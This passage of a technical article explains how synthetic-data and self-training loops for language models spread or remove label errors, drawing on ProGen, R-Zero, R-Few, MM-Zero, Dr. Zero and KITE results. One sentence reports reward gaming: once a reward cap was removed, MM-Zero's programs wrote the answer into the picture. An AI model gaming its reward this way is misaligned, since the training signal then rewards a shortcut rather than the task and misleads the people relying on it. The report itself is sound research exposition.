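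−(p − y)(p′ − y′)(x · x′)

For two similar texts, x · x′ is positive. If both are labelled "positive", p − y and p′ − y′ are both negative, so their product is positive and the score is negative. A negative score means the training example counts as helpful, whether or not the labels are right. Two sarcastic reviews wrongly labelled positive therefore each count as helpful when scored against the other. If one of them is the validation example, a correctly labelled sarcastic review gets a positive score against it and counts as harmful. Reverse cross-entropy changes the size of these scores but not their sign.

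### How a bad start spreads

Wrong labels can spread through the demonstrations. If 10 of the 50 reviews in the pool have the wrong label, a prompt with eight demonstrations drawn at random has about an 86% chance of including at least one of them. Half of the 1,000 new texts in each round come from prompts with demonstrations, so each review in the pool appears in about 80 prompts per round. A hostile review labelled positive therefore serves as an example for dozens of new reviews that are supposed to be positive.

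They can also spread through the student. A student that has learned to treat sarcastic praise as sincere already fits the mislabelled reviews, so their scores are close to zero. If the validation set contains the same mistake, a correctly labelled sarcastic review counts as harmful, as with SunGen, and is unlikely to enter the pool.

Faults can also spread through the validation set, which keeps the faults of the plain prompt even if later batches improve. In their limitations section, Ye and colleagues warn that a wrongly labelled validation example can lead the student to treat nearby mislabelled training examples as correct.

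These routes reinforce one another, because mislabelled demonstrations produce more mislabelled training examples, which raise the student's confidence in the wrong labels. The effect of further rounds should also depend on why the first batch was bad. If the prompt was weak but some of the output interprets the task as intended, selecting that output can make the task clearer in the next prompt. If the generator knows little about the subject, reusing its own texts can't supply the facts it lacks. For example, symptoms it invented for a rare disease would only become demonstrations of how to describe that disease.

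### What happened on reviews

In the experiments, the loop improved the data. Ye and colleagues compared several sources of demonstrations on three of their datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), reviews of electronic products (Elec) and restaurant reviews (Yelp). The table shows the accuracy of DistilBERT, averaged over several prompts.

| Demonstrations | SST-2 | Elec | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
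| None (ZeroGen) | 82.77 | 85.35 | 87.84 |
| Synthetic, chosen at random | 86.81 | 87.94 | 87.96 |
| Synthetic, selected with ordinary cross-entropy | 86.77 | 87.74 | 89.12 |
| Synthetic, selected with reverse cross-entropy (ProGen) | 87.20 | 89.00 | 89.39 |
| Real | 90.20 | 91.02 | 91.43 |

On SST-2, random synthetic demonstrations produced 4.0 of the 4.4 points that ProGen gained. Selecting demonstrations with the influence function added only 0.4 points, or about three of the roughly 800 test sentences. On Yelp, random demonstrations added almost nothing and selection added 1.4 points. So the influence function helps on some datasets, but much of ProGen's gain may come just from showing the generator some finished reviews.

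The last row probably overstates the benefit of real demonstrations, because Ye and colleagues took them from the test set. They removed generated texts that overlapped heavily with the demonstrations, but the generator could still pick up the test set's subjects and style. On SST-2, the student trained on this generated data beat one trained on the real training set, which scored 89.68.

The results for each prompt are the best evidence that a poor start does not always get worse. The table shows them for Elec. A classifier trained on real reviews measured the share of correct labels.

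| Prompt for a positive review | Correct labels, ZeroGen | Correct labels, ProGen | Student, ZeroGen | Student, ProGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive electronic product Review: | 62.44 | 74.48 | 81.85 | 88.00 |
| The electronic product review in positive sentiment is: | 79.64 | 80.86 | 86.62 | 90.27 |
| The same, with a product name made up first | 82.99 | 84.30 | 87.58 | 88.72 |

ProGen helped the worst prompt most. Across all five datasets, it raised DistilBERT's average from 82.94% to 86.51% and cut the standard deviation between prompts from 4.96 to 0.84 points, so the choice of wording mattered much less. Diversity fell only slightly, with Self-BLEU on Elec rising by 1 to 4 points out of 100.

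The student's accuracy helps explain the improvement. With the worst prompt, more than a third of the labels appeared to be wrong, yet the student classified 81.85% of real reviews correctly. That is only possible if most of the errors were scattered, so that the right label was still the most common one for most kinds of review. Because the student was more accurate than the labels it was trained on, it could help select better examples.

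ProGen also improved on ZeroGen with a weaker student. An LSTM trained on data from the terse prompt reached 60.33% accuracy on IMDb under ZeroGen and 77.43% under ProGen.

Ye and colleagues also tested the selector on human-labelled data in which they had reversed a portion of the labels, such as 40%. They checked whether removing the examples the selector rated most helpful made a student model worse. Both loss functions found valuable examples with a clean validation set, but only reverse cross-entropy did so reliably with a noisy one. This supports their choice of loss, but flipping labels on an arbitrary portion of the data doesn't reproduce errors confined to one kind of review.

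These experiments don't test the extremely poor start that Ye and colleagues warn about, because all five datasets involve sorting reviews into two classes, and even the terse prompt produced mostly correct labels on Elec.

### A small model of selection

Some simple algebra shows when a loop should improve its data and when it should make them worse. The numbers here are invented. Let c be the share of correct examples in a batch. A selector keeps correct examples at a rate s and wrong ones at a rate r. The share of correct examples among those it keeps is

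c′ = cs / (cs + (1 − c)r)

If c is 0.8, s is 0.9 and r is 0.5, the share rises to 0.72/0.82, or 0.88. If c is 0.4, s is 0.4 and r is 0.6, it falls to 0.16/0.52, or 0.31. Dividing the correct share by the wrong share makes the rule clearer:

c′/(1 − c′) = (s/r) × c/(1 − c)

If a selector keeps a fraction s of the right examples and a fraction r of the wrong ones, each selection multiplies the ratio of right to wrong examples by s/r. The data improve whenever s exceeds r, even if most of the batch is wrong. But if the selector is trained on the batch and most labels on some kind of text are wrong, it will tend to learn the wrong label for that text, and r will exceed s there.

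The next table shows both cases over several batches. In the "full copying" columns, each new batch has the same share of correct examples as the pool it imitates. In the "half" columns, the generator writes half of each batch without demonstrations, as in ProGen, and that half is only as accurate as the first batch. The two rates stay fixed.

| Batch | Good start, full copying | Good start, half | Bad start, full copying | Bad start, half |
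|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% | 31% | 35% |
| 3 | 93% | 85% | 23% | 33% |
| 4 | 96% | 86% | 16% | 33% |
| 6 | 99% | 86% | 8% | 32% |

Writing half of each batch from the plain prompt limits both the improvement and the damage. This may be partly why ProGen's label correctness on Elec was still well below 100% after 100 rounds, though a generator that imitates its demonstrations imperfectly would have the same effect.

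A batch can also improve on average while part of it gets worse. Suppose 1,000 reviews include 900 plain ones, 760 of them correctly labeled, and 100 sarcastic ones, 40 of them correctly labeled. The selector uses the good rates on plain reviews and the bad rates on sarcastic ones.

| | Plain, right | Plain, wrong | Sarcastic, right | Sarcastic, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 760 | 140 | 40 | 60 |
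| After selection | 684 | 70 | 16 | 36 |

Overall label correctness rises from 80% to 87%, but among sarcastic reviews it falls from 40% to 31%, and these reviews shrink from 10% to 6% of the set. An engineer who tracked only the average would conclude that the loop was working. The Elec figures are also averages, so they can't rule out a similar decline in some small group of reviews.

### When a selector does worse than chance

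In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe a selector that produced a worse training set than random choice did. They used strong OpenAI models to write questions and answers for student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each round, the student answered questions from an existing dataset, a selector picked 1,000 of them, and the stronger model wrote new questions based on those. They then retrained the student from its original parameters on all the synthetic data generated so far.

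The study compared several selectors on school mathematics, harder mathematics, logic puzzles and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Depending on the task, random selection needed 1.3 to 2 times as many examples to match the best selector. The most reliable method was to pick the questions on which the student was least certain of its answer. This method did better overall than asking a large language model to judge the answers, and it cost less.

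On the Game of 24, however, a selector that used a reward model did worse than random choice. A reward model is trained to score the quality of answers, and this one was meant to find questions that the student answered badly. Kessler and colleagues found that it gave higher scores to long answers, and they suspect that the game was unlike anything in its training data. Thin coverage of a task in the training data can therefore affect the selector as well as the generator. An engineer with real test data could detect the problem by comparing the selector with random choice for a round or two.

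The same task shows how to get correct examples from a model that is bad at it. OpenAI's o3-mini solved only 22.6% of the games, but Kessler and colleagues had it work backwards from known solutions. For instance, one can take 13 × 8 − 10 × 8 = 24, replace the first two numbers with unknowns, and solve a × b − 10 × 8 = 24 to get a new game with 26, 4, 10 and 8. A program can check the arithmetic. A student trained on 6,000 such examples solved 85.0% of the games. On the other three tasks, the stronger model was right more than 90% of the time, and the researchers assumed that its answers were correct. They did not test their method when a weak model writes the answers and nothing checks them.

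### What new text inherits from its seeds

A loop can spread a fault only if new texts inherit it from the texts they are based on. Kessler and colleagues measured whether new questions inherit two properties, the student's uncertainty about a question and the reward model's score for the student's answer. They compared each seed question with the question generated from it, then whole sets of seeds with the sets generated from them.

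The correlation was weak but clearly above zero for single questions, and very high between the median scores of whole sets. Both results can hold because the generator changes each question in unpredictable ways, and these changes largely cancel out over a set. Averaging over 1,000 independent examples reduces random variation by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000.

Deleting every text generated from one bad seed may remove many good ones, because a single seed is a poor guide to the texts generated from it. A pool of demonstrations that is too easy or too hard overall will probably produce a batch with the same fault, so the pool's overall make-up deserves more attention than any single seed. Kessler and colleagues did not measure how wrong labels carry over from seeds to new texts, and the pattern may be different there.

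A seed's label can also fail to fit the text generated from it. In *Backprompting*, Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a detector of health advice in language model output. They defined advice as an explicit recommendation about what a person should do. For each seed text, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a question that the text might answer, then wrote a new answer to that question. One seed recommended that Georgian public health specialists give priority to certain interventions for HIV patients. The model wrote a question about what those specialists should do, but its answer was an announcement of a conference on HIV in Georgia, with no recommendation.

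The table shows what became of the seeds from two datasets, all of which contained health advice.

| Seed dataset | Seeds | New text still about health | New text still advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting-Health-Advice | 2,747 | 71.24% | 18.06% |
| HealthE | 3,400 | 97.12% | 54.32% |

Cheng and colleagues grouped similar new texts into clusters, labelled the text at the centre of each cluster by hand and gave that label to the rest of the cluster. If they had copied each seed's label to the new text, 82% of the labels on the first set would have been wrong. When they checked a sample, 87.5% to 90% of the new labels on these two sets were right. Most of the errors were health texts labelled as advice, so the true share of advice may be lower than the table shows.

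These figures come from a single step. If every step kept 54.32% of the advice, only 30% would remain after two steps and 16% after three. A loop with no relabelling would soon produce "advice" that was mostly general information about health. The texts were still useful once relabelled. Cheng and colleagues' best detector, trained in two stages on real and relabelled synthetic data, reached 85.32% accuracy, compared with 81.34% for one trained only on real data. They suspect that some drift helps because it exposes the detector to a wider range of text, and much of the text a detector processes in use is irrelevant to its task.

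### Good and bad source text

Studies of pretraining data show how much the quality of the source matters when a model rewrites existing text. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, DatologyAI (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on equal parts of good web text and other material, then averaged their scores on 14 benchmarks. The average was 49.2% when the other material was rewritten from good web text, 48.6% when it was rewritten from ordinary, lower-quality web text, and 45.6% when it was lower-quality web text that had not been rewritten.

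Better source text therefore added 0.6 points, while rewriting the poorer text added 3.0. The comparison may understate the value of good sources, because the model in the first condition saw the same good web pages twice, once in the original and once rewritten, while the model trained on rewritten poor text saw more new material.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) later found, in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, that the real text mixed into the training set has a large effect on this gap. They had a small model rewrite web pages as step-by-step tutorials. They sorted the pages by educational quality and trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on half rewritten and half original text. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

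| Source of the tutorials | Original text in the mix | Score |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality pages | High-quality pages | 14.30 |
| Low-quality pages | High-quality pages | 12.99 |
| Low-quality pages | Low-quality pages | 9.63 |

Tutorials made from low-quality pages lowered the score by 1.3 points when the rest of the training text was good, and by 4.7 points when the rest was poor too. Training on original high-quality pages alone gave a score of 11.82, so adding tutorials to good text helped even when they were made from poor pages. Including good real text can thus make up for much of the weakness of the seed pages.

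Neither study followed a fault over several rounds. Rewriting also gives the model the facts, whereas a ZeroGen prompt supplies little more than a label. The results are therefore most relevant to loops that return to real documents in each round and give little reassurance about loops that use only their own output.

A generator also adds faults that were not in the source. When Niklaus and colleagues had Qwen 3 turn web pages into mathematics problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with the same word, "Problem:". SmolLM2 varied its openings much more and produced better training data, even though only 68% of its outputs in a smaller sample had complete solutions, compared with all of Qwen 3's. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the better data to this greater variety. If a generator's outputs are reused as its examples in later rounds, the repetition could increase, because most of the examples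 would have the same opening.

### Rewriting the same text many times

The simplest loop feeds each output back in as the next input, with no selector. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), texts processed this way either keep drifting or fall into cycles. If the model always takes the most probable next word, the text usually settles on one version or a short cycle of versions, after which more rounds add no variety.

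How much information the text loses depends partly on what the model knows. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly translated English text into other languages and back. The amount of distortion depended on how similar the other language was to English and how common it was in the models' training data. Translating through a language the model saw little of in training can therefore distort the text further in every round, even if the text starts and ends in English.

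In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) measured the effect on two medical tasks. They had language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rewrite hospital notes, then rewrite the result, for five rounds in all. After each round, they trained new classifiers on the rewritten notes. The labels came from the hospital's records, so only the text could deteriorate.

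Accuracy at predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days stayed about the same, but accuracy at assigning nearly 8,000 diagnosis and procedure codes fell gradually, in some cases by a large margin. Predicting a return depends on the patient's general condition, which most rewrites preserve. A rare code may depend on one phrase, and later rounds can't restore that phrase once a rewrite has dropped it.

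Even one rewrite could lose many of a note's facts. In a check of 25 notes, Llama-3.1's rewrites supported only 59% of the facts in the originals, and 31% for the five longest notes. Splitting those five into pieces of about 150 words raised the figure to 79%, but the share of the rewrites' statements that the originals supported fell from 90% to 87%. When the model saw only part of a note, it sometimes filled gaps with plausible inventions.

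Liu and colleagues also found that the errors followed patterns, and the most common was misreading the clinical context. In one rewritten note, a test of a patient's iron levels became treatment with iron supplements. Nothing in that note would show that the treatment never happened, so a second rewrite based on it could repeat the error. An engineer who wants several versions of a note can keep an error in one from spreading to the others by making each version from the original.

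## Retraining the generator on its own output

The loops described so far don't change the generator's parameters. If ProGen picks bad demonstrations, an engineer can delete them, and they won't affect the next batch. Training the generator on its own output moves the faults from the prompt into the parameters, where they can affect every later request. Nobody knows how to find and remove the effect of one bad example on the parameters, so the practical remedy is to go back to an earlier copy of the model and train it again on better data.

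### Errors that grow and cases that disappear

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a certain kind of question 60% of the time. Retraining it on a random sample of its own answers should leave that rate about the same. But most retraining loops select the answers the model gives most often or most confidently. In this case, that selection favours the wrong answer, so the error grows with each round. Errors grow in the same way when a selector for demonstrations favours wrong examples.

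Retraining can also make rare cases disappear, even if every example is correct. Suppose one film review in 1,000 is about a silent film, and each new model learns from 1,000 reviews written by the previous one. The chance that a training set contains no reviews of silent films is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that learned only from that set would not write about silent films, and neither would its successors. Researchers call this loss of range "model collapse", although some use the term for any decline in performance after training on synthetic data.

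*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) calls the growth of errors "concept drift" and the loss of range "diversity collapse". The two problems need separate repairs, because correcting wrong answers does not bring back missing questions, or vice versa.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

The damage depends heavily on whether the real data stay in the training set. To see why, suppose a generator learns only the average length of a film review. The first model estimates this average from N real reviews, and because of chance its estimate has a variance v. It then writes N reviews whose lengths scatter around that estimate, and the next model learns from those.

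If the new reviews replace the old ones, each round adds another chance error of variance v. After t rounds, the variance is (t + 1)v, which grows without limit. If the new reviews are added to the old ones, the batch from round t makes up only 1/(t + 1) of the training set, so its chance error shrinks by that factor. The total variance is then

v × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/(t + 1)²)

This never exceeds about 1.64v, however many rounds there are.

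Suppose the generator also has a systematic fault and always writes reviews b words shorter than the average it has learned. If each round's output replaces the training data, the average falls by b every round. If the output is added to the existing data instead, the average falls by b/(t + 1) in round t. The total fall is then b(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), which grows slowly but without limit.

| Rounds | Variance, replacing | Variance, adding | Drift, replacing | Drift, adding |
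|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2v | 1.25v | 1b | 0.5b |
| 10 | 11v | 1.56v | 10b | 2.0b |
| 100 | 101v | 1.64v | 100b | 4.2b |

Keeping the real data therefore caps random error but only slows the growth of systematic error. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* summarises studies whose findings are consistent with this. One found that test error stays bounded when synthetic data accumulate alongside the original real data, while another found that collapse can persist unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. An engineer who starts with no real data, as in ZeroGen, can keep the first synthetic batch, but this also keeps the batch's faults.

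### R-Zero

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a loop that starts with no training examples. They made two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them.

1. The Challenger writes problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which the loop treats as correct.
2. The Challenger learns by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. If p̂ is the share of answers that match the pseudo-label, the reward is 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|, minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the batch.
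3. The retrained Challenger writes 8,000 problems. The loop keeps those for which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers match the pseudo-label.
4. The Solver trains on these problems, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

The Challenger's reward is 1 when half the Solver's answers agree and 0 when they all do, so it learns to write problems that are hard for the Solver but still solvable. No person or outside model checks the answers during training.

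The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. The score is an average over seven mathematics benchmarks. Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels against answers from GPT-4o on 200 problems per round, and separately against answers from Gemini.

| Round | Benchmark score | Pseudo-labels correct (GPT-4o) | Pseudo-labels correct (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.57 | | |
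| 1 | 48.06 | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 69.0% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.52 | | 42.2% |

The two checks differ by 8 to 14 points, and neither GPT-4o nor Gemini is always right, so the exact levels are uncertain. But both show a clear decline. With 200 problems per round, the margin of error is 6 or 7 points, so chance cannot explain a fall from 79% to 63%.

### How scores rose while the labels got worse

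The pseudo-labels were for different problems in each round, and the problems became harder. The Solver saved after round one got 59% of round one's problems right but 47% of round three's. The benchmarks stayed the same, so a Solver could improve on them while its answers to the increasingly hard problems became less reliable.

The pseudo-labels were also still more accurate than the Solver's individual answers. On round three's problems, 63% of the pseudo-labels were correct, while no version of the Solver that Huang and colleagues tested scored above 50.5%. As with scattered label errors, the right answer can win with only 40% of the votes if the wrong votes are split among different answers. Training on the winning answers then makes the Solver more consistent at problems it could already solve some of the time.

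The same process makes the Solver more consistently wrong on other problems. Suppose each problem has one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and the Solver picks between them by majority vote over eleven attempts. Whichever answer it gives 60% of the time will win the vote about 75% of the time. If the retrained Solver then gives each answer as often as that answer won, the more common one will win about 97% of the time in the next round. The table shows how this affects 100 invented problems, of which 70 start with the right answer ahead.

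| Problems | Right at first | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 with the right answer ahead | 60% | 75% | 97% |
| 30 with the wrong answer ahead | 40% | 25% | 3% |
| All 100 | 54% | 60% | 69% |

The average rises by 15 points while the Solver becomes almost certain of 30 wrong answers. The average cannot rise above 70%, and by then the Solver's attempts agree so closely that another vote would not correct any more answers.

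R-Zero's score fell in round four. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong pseudo-labels were the main cause. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline when 70.6% of its pseudo-labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 48.8%. Models therefore don't all begin to decline at the same label accuracy, but smaller models may tolerate fewer errors, so wrong labels could still have contributed.

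They suggest model collapse as another cause, and variety did matter in their experiments, where removing the penalty for repetition lowered the mathematics score from 49.07 to 45.76. Using one model for both roles was also worse, with a score that peaked at 47.31 in round one and fell in every later round. Its pseudo-labels were less accurate throughout, possibly because a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

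### Adding a few thousand human examples

Yu, Liang and colleagues built R-Few, a version of R-Zero that uses a small share of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. They tried 1% and 5% (about 2,300 and 11,600 examples). The Challenger sees zero to five of these examples before writing each question, and the Solver trains on both human and synthetic questions, with extra weight on the human ones. The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning.

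| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human set | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human set | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, the whole human set | 54.3 | 56.0 |

For the 8B model, 5% of the human set was enough to match a model trained on all of it, but the 4B model remained 3.6 points behind. About two-fifths of the 8B model's gain in average score from using 5% instead of 1% came from one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, where the score rose from 40.4 to 46.5.

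Some of R-Few's advantage over R-Zero comes from a different way of choosing problems by difficulty. On mathematics, the 8B model averaged 67.6 with R-Zero, 71.0 with R-Few, and 69.1 with R-Few when the researchers removed this selection. The human examples probably account for much of the remaining advantage.

They also seem to have kept the questions varied. During R-Zero's first 50 training steps, a measure of how many different word pairs the questions contained fell from 35 to below 20. It later recovered, but only because the questions had become very long, and longer texts contain more word pairs. The extra length also made the questions harder to answer, though they didn't require deeper reasoning. R-Few's questions stayed about the same length and just as varied. An engineer who tracks a diversity score during training should therefore track text length too.

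### Documents, programs and search engines

Human examples are not the only way to tie a loop to something outside it. In SPICE, as Yu, Liang and colleagues describe it, the Challenger reads a document and writes a question whose answer appears there, so the pseudo-label comes from the document and not from a vote. For a valid question, the Challenger's reward is

exp(−(V − 0.25)²/0.02)

V is the variance of the Solver's results, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the Solver is right with probability p, V is p(1 − p). The reward is 1 when p is 0.5 (V = 0.25) and falls to about 0.28 when p is 0.9. SPICE did better than R-Few on the 4B model without using any human-labelled questions. Absolute Zero uses programming tasks and runs the code to check the answers. The scores for SPICE and Absolute Zero both come from the SPICE paper, so small differences from R-Few mean little.

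*MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to models that answer questions about pictures. A Proposer describes a picture and writes questions about it, a Coder writes a program to draw it, and a Solver answers the questions. Running the program shows whether it produces a picture, but a majority vote still supplies the answers to the hard questions. An 8B model's average over ten benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 53.0 in the first round, then to 53.1, 54.1, 54.2 and 54.5 over the next four, so more than half the gain came in round one. A 4B model scored 53.5 after one round and 53.4 after three.

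Variety was essential here too. Without a reward for covering different kinds of picture, the 8B model reached 51.7 in round one but fell to 49.4 by round three, slightly below where it started. The system had begun to produce mostly easy-to-draw types of picture, such as histograms. In another test, Li, Du and colleagues removed a cap on the reward for questions the Solver could easily answer, and the programs increasingly wrote the answer into the picture.

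In *Dr. Zero*, Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026) gave a search engine over Wikipedia to both the model that writes questions and the model that answers them. The score is the share of answers that exactly match the reference, averaged over seven question sets.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.304 | 0.319 | 0.326 |
| 7B | 0.366 | 0.372 | 0.360 |

Further rounds brought little or no improvement. The 7B model's decline may be partly technical, because its training was less stable and more often ran into inconsistent text encoding between search steps. At 3B, Dr. Zero scored 0.326, against 0.256 for a version of R-Zero that the researchers had also given a search engine. So access to real text is not enough, and how the loop uses it matters a great deal. Dr. Zero trains its question writer to base each answer on retrieved passages and to produce questions that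 take several searches to answer.

### When rounds repair a bad start

Older theory covers self-training, in which a model labels new inputs and its successor learns from those labels. Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, studied two classes of points that form overlapping clouds on opposite sides of a centre. The classifier is a direction in space, and it labels each point by which side of the centre the point lies on along that direction. Let α be the correlation between the first classifier's direction and the ideal one. In each round, the classifier labels u new points. The next direction is the average of those points after reversing the sign of each one labelled negative.

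When the points have many dimensions, p, and every pseudo-label counts, the angle θ between the new direction and the ideal one satisfies

cot θ = (1 − 2e + σαΛ) / (σ√((1 − α²)Λ² + p/u))

Here e is the first classifier's error rate, σ is the spread of each cloud, and Λ is √(2/π) × exp(−α²/2σ²). A larger cot θ means a better classifier. Under the square root, the Λ² term is error inherited from the first classifier, and p/u is new error from using a limited number of points.

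The formula gives the number of points at which a round of retraining neither helps nor harms. The figures below use p = 400 and σ = 0.75, for which the ideal classifier is 91% accurate.

| First classifier's accuracy | New points needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 61% | about 100 |
| 75% | about 160 |
| 86% | about 450 |

In this model, a better classifier needs more unlabelled data to improve, because it has fewer errors to remove and a small sample can easily add more errors than it removes. A poor classifier can improve quickly if it is better than chance. At exactly chance, α is 0 and e is one half, so the numerator is 0 and no number of points will help. Below chance, the numerator is negative, and further rounds move the classifier towards the exact opposite of the right one.

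Each round also needs fresh points. In simulations by Oymak and Gulcu, three rounds with fresh points did noticeably better than many rounds with the same ones, because relabelling the same points can lock in early mistakes.

Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, explain why too many rounds can do harm even with fresh inputs. They analysed linear models with more parameters than training examples. The first model learns from noisy labels, and each successor learns from the same number of new inputs, labelled by the model before it. Because there are too few examples to determine all the parameters, each successor recovers only part of what its predecessor learned. It loses some of the noise, but also some of the real pattern in the data.

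The noise disappears faster than the signal because it is spread over every direction, while the signal survives well in directions where the inputs vary a lot. Let τ = p/n − 1, where p is the number of parameters and n is the number of examples, and let s be the variance of the inputs in a feature's direction, where an ordinary direction has variance 1. Each round multiplies the variance of the inherited noise by 1/(1 + τ) and the signal for that feature by s/(s + τ). When p is twice n, τ is 1, and the amounts left are as follows.

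| Round | Noise | Strong feature (s = 25) | Weak feature (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 100% | 96% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 92% | 44% |
| 2 | 25% | 89% | 30% |
| 5 | 3% | 79% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65% | 1% |

Total error can therefore fall at first and rise later. A feature that appears in few examples has low variance, so it would be among the first to disappear, like the silent films.

Wu and colleagues also tested this on an image classifier, with 10,000 pictures per round. When they corrupted 40% of the first model's labels, its error on clean test pictures was 47.7%. The error fell to 43.6% by round two and then rose to 45.0%. When they corrupted 80%, the error fell through all four rounds because there was much more noise to remove. So the best time to stop depends on how noisy the first labels were, and the simplest way to find it is to use a clean test set.

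### Why the theory does not cover systematic errors

Both theories describe how self-training removes random errors. In the linear model, suppose the true pattern is β but the first labels contain a consistent mistake d, so that they follow β + d plus noise. The successors then treat β + d as the pattern. They remove the random noise around it, and a mistake in a strong direction lasts as long as real signal there would. (Wu and colleagues use "systematic error" for lost signal, which is a different problem.)

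Self-training can also teach a model the wrong distinction. In an example from Oymak and Gulcu, the widest gap in the data does not separate the two classes, and a model trained without labels splits the data at that gap anyway. With film reviews, the model could separate reviews of horror films from reviews of comedies when the task is to separate praise from criticism.

These results also assume that every round uses real inputs and that a model supplies only the labels. A generator that writes its own reviews can drift in both subject matter and labelling, so the favourable results apply least to loops that start from a prompt alone.

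### Signals from outside the loop

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, propose a general condition for success. Let X be the truth about the task and Zₜ the model after round t. The mutual information I(X; Zₜ) measures how much the model reveals about X. In a closed loop, everything in the next model comes from the current one and from chance, so

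I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about where they came from. If the loop also uses an outside signal S, such as test results or human labels, the limit becomes

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The last term is the information about the task that S adds to what the model already contains. A second language model would add almost nothing if it lacked the same Kanuri vocabulary that the generator lacks.

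R-Zero improved for three rounds without outside answers, which is consistent with the inequality because mutual information measures what the weights contain, not how reliably the model uses it. If the Solver finds the right answer in six attempts out of ten, its weights already contain the knowledge, and training on the vote can make it answer correctly more often. Such gains should run out, as R-Zero's did. Li, Sun and Deng go further and predict that a closed loop will collapse, but the inequality alone does not establish that, since it allows the information to stay the same forever. An outside signal does not guarantee progress either, because the second formula gives only an upper limit.

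The signal also has to stay fixed while the model changes. Li, Sun and Deng describe a judge model that had to work out for itself what a good response required and then learned from its own earlier verdicts. It accepted fewer responses in every round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, even though the responses did not change. They give no figures, so this is more an illustration than a result. A fixed judge avoids this drift, but a constant bias in its verdicts would still skew every round in the same direction.

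### KITE

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* introduces KITE, a method that combines an outside signal with questions aimed at the model's weaknesses. KITE grew out of a test on school mathematics in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on accumulated synthetic data. The model improved at some skills it already had, such as problems about money, but got worse at weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. A model left to choose its own questions tends to write about what it does well, and each round of KITE tries to prevent this.

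1. Test the current model on its training questions. A statistical method from educational testing uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate which skills the model lacks.
2. Have the model write new questions about those skills, while raising the chance of less likely words. KITE multiplies each word's probability by rᵅ, where r is its rank. With α = 1, a top-ranked word with a probability of 0.5 and a fourth-ranked word with 0.1 go from a ratio of 5 to 1 to a ratio of 5 to 4.
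3. Have the model answer each question several times, and score how much the answers differ in meaning, giving more weight to the likelier ones. The score is 0 if they all mean the same and log 2, or about 0.69, if they divide evenly between two unrelated meanings. Keep questions with middling scores.
4. Have an outside model, GPT-5-mini, check and correct the answers.
5. Fine-tune the original model, not the latest one, on the human data and all the synthetic data so far.

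Step 5 starts again from the original model, which keeps faults from building up in the weights, although they can still pass through the data. The table shows average scores on four reasoning benchmarks after five rounds. The Self-Instruct column shows the scores when that method is used to write the questions, with the same answer checks and accumulated data.

| Model | Before training | Human data only | Self-Instruct | KITE |
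|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 72.86 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 61.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 48.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 45.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 59.19 |

Adding Self-Instruct questions gave worse results than using the human data alone, even when the answers were checked. KITE beat the human data on all five models, but only by 0.7 to 1.0 points. In a longer run with Llama-3.2-3B, scores rose on every benchmark for nine rounds, by less each time.

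Targeting weaknesses mattered most. Without it, Llama-3-8B's average score fell from 45.2 to 43.2, slightly below its score before any training. Removing the adjustment for less likely words lowered the score by only 0.3 points.

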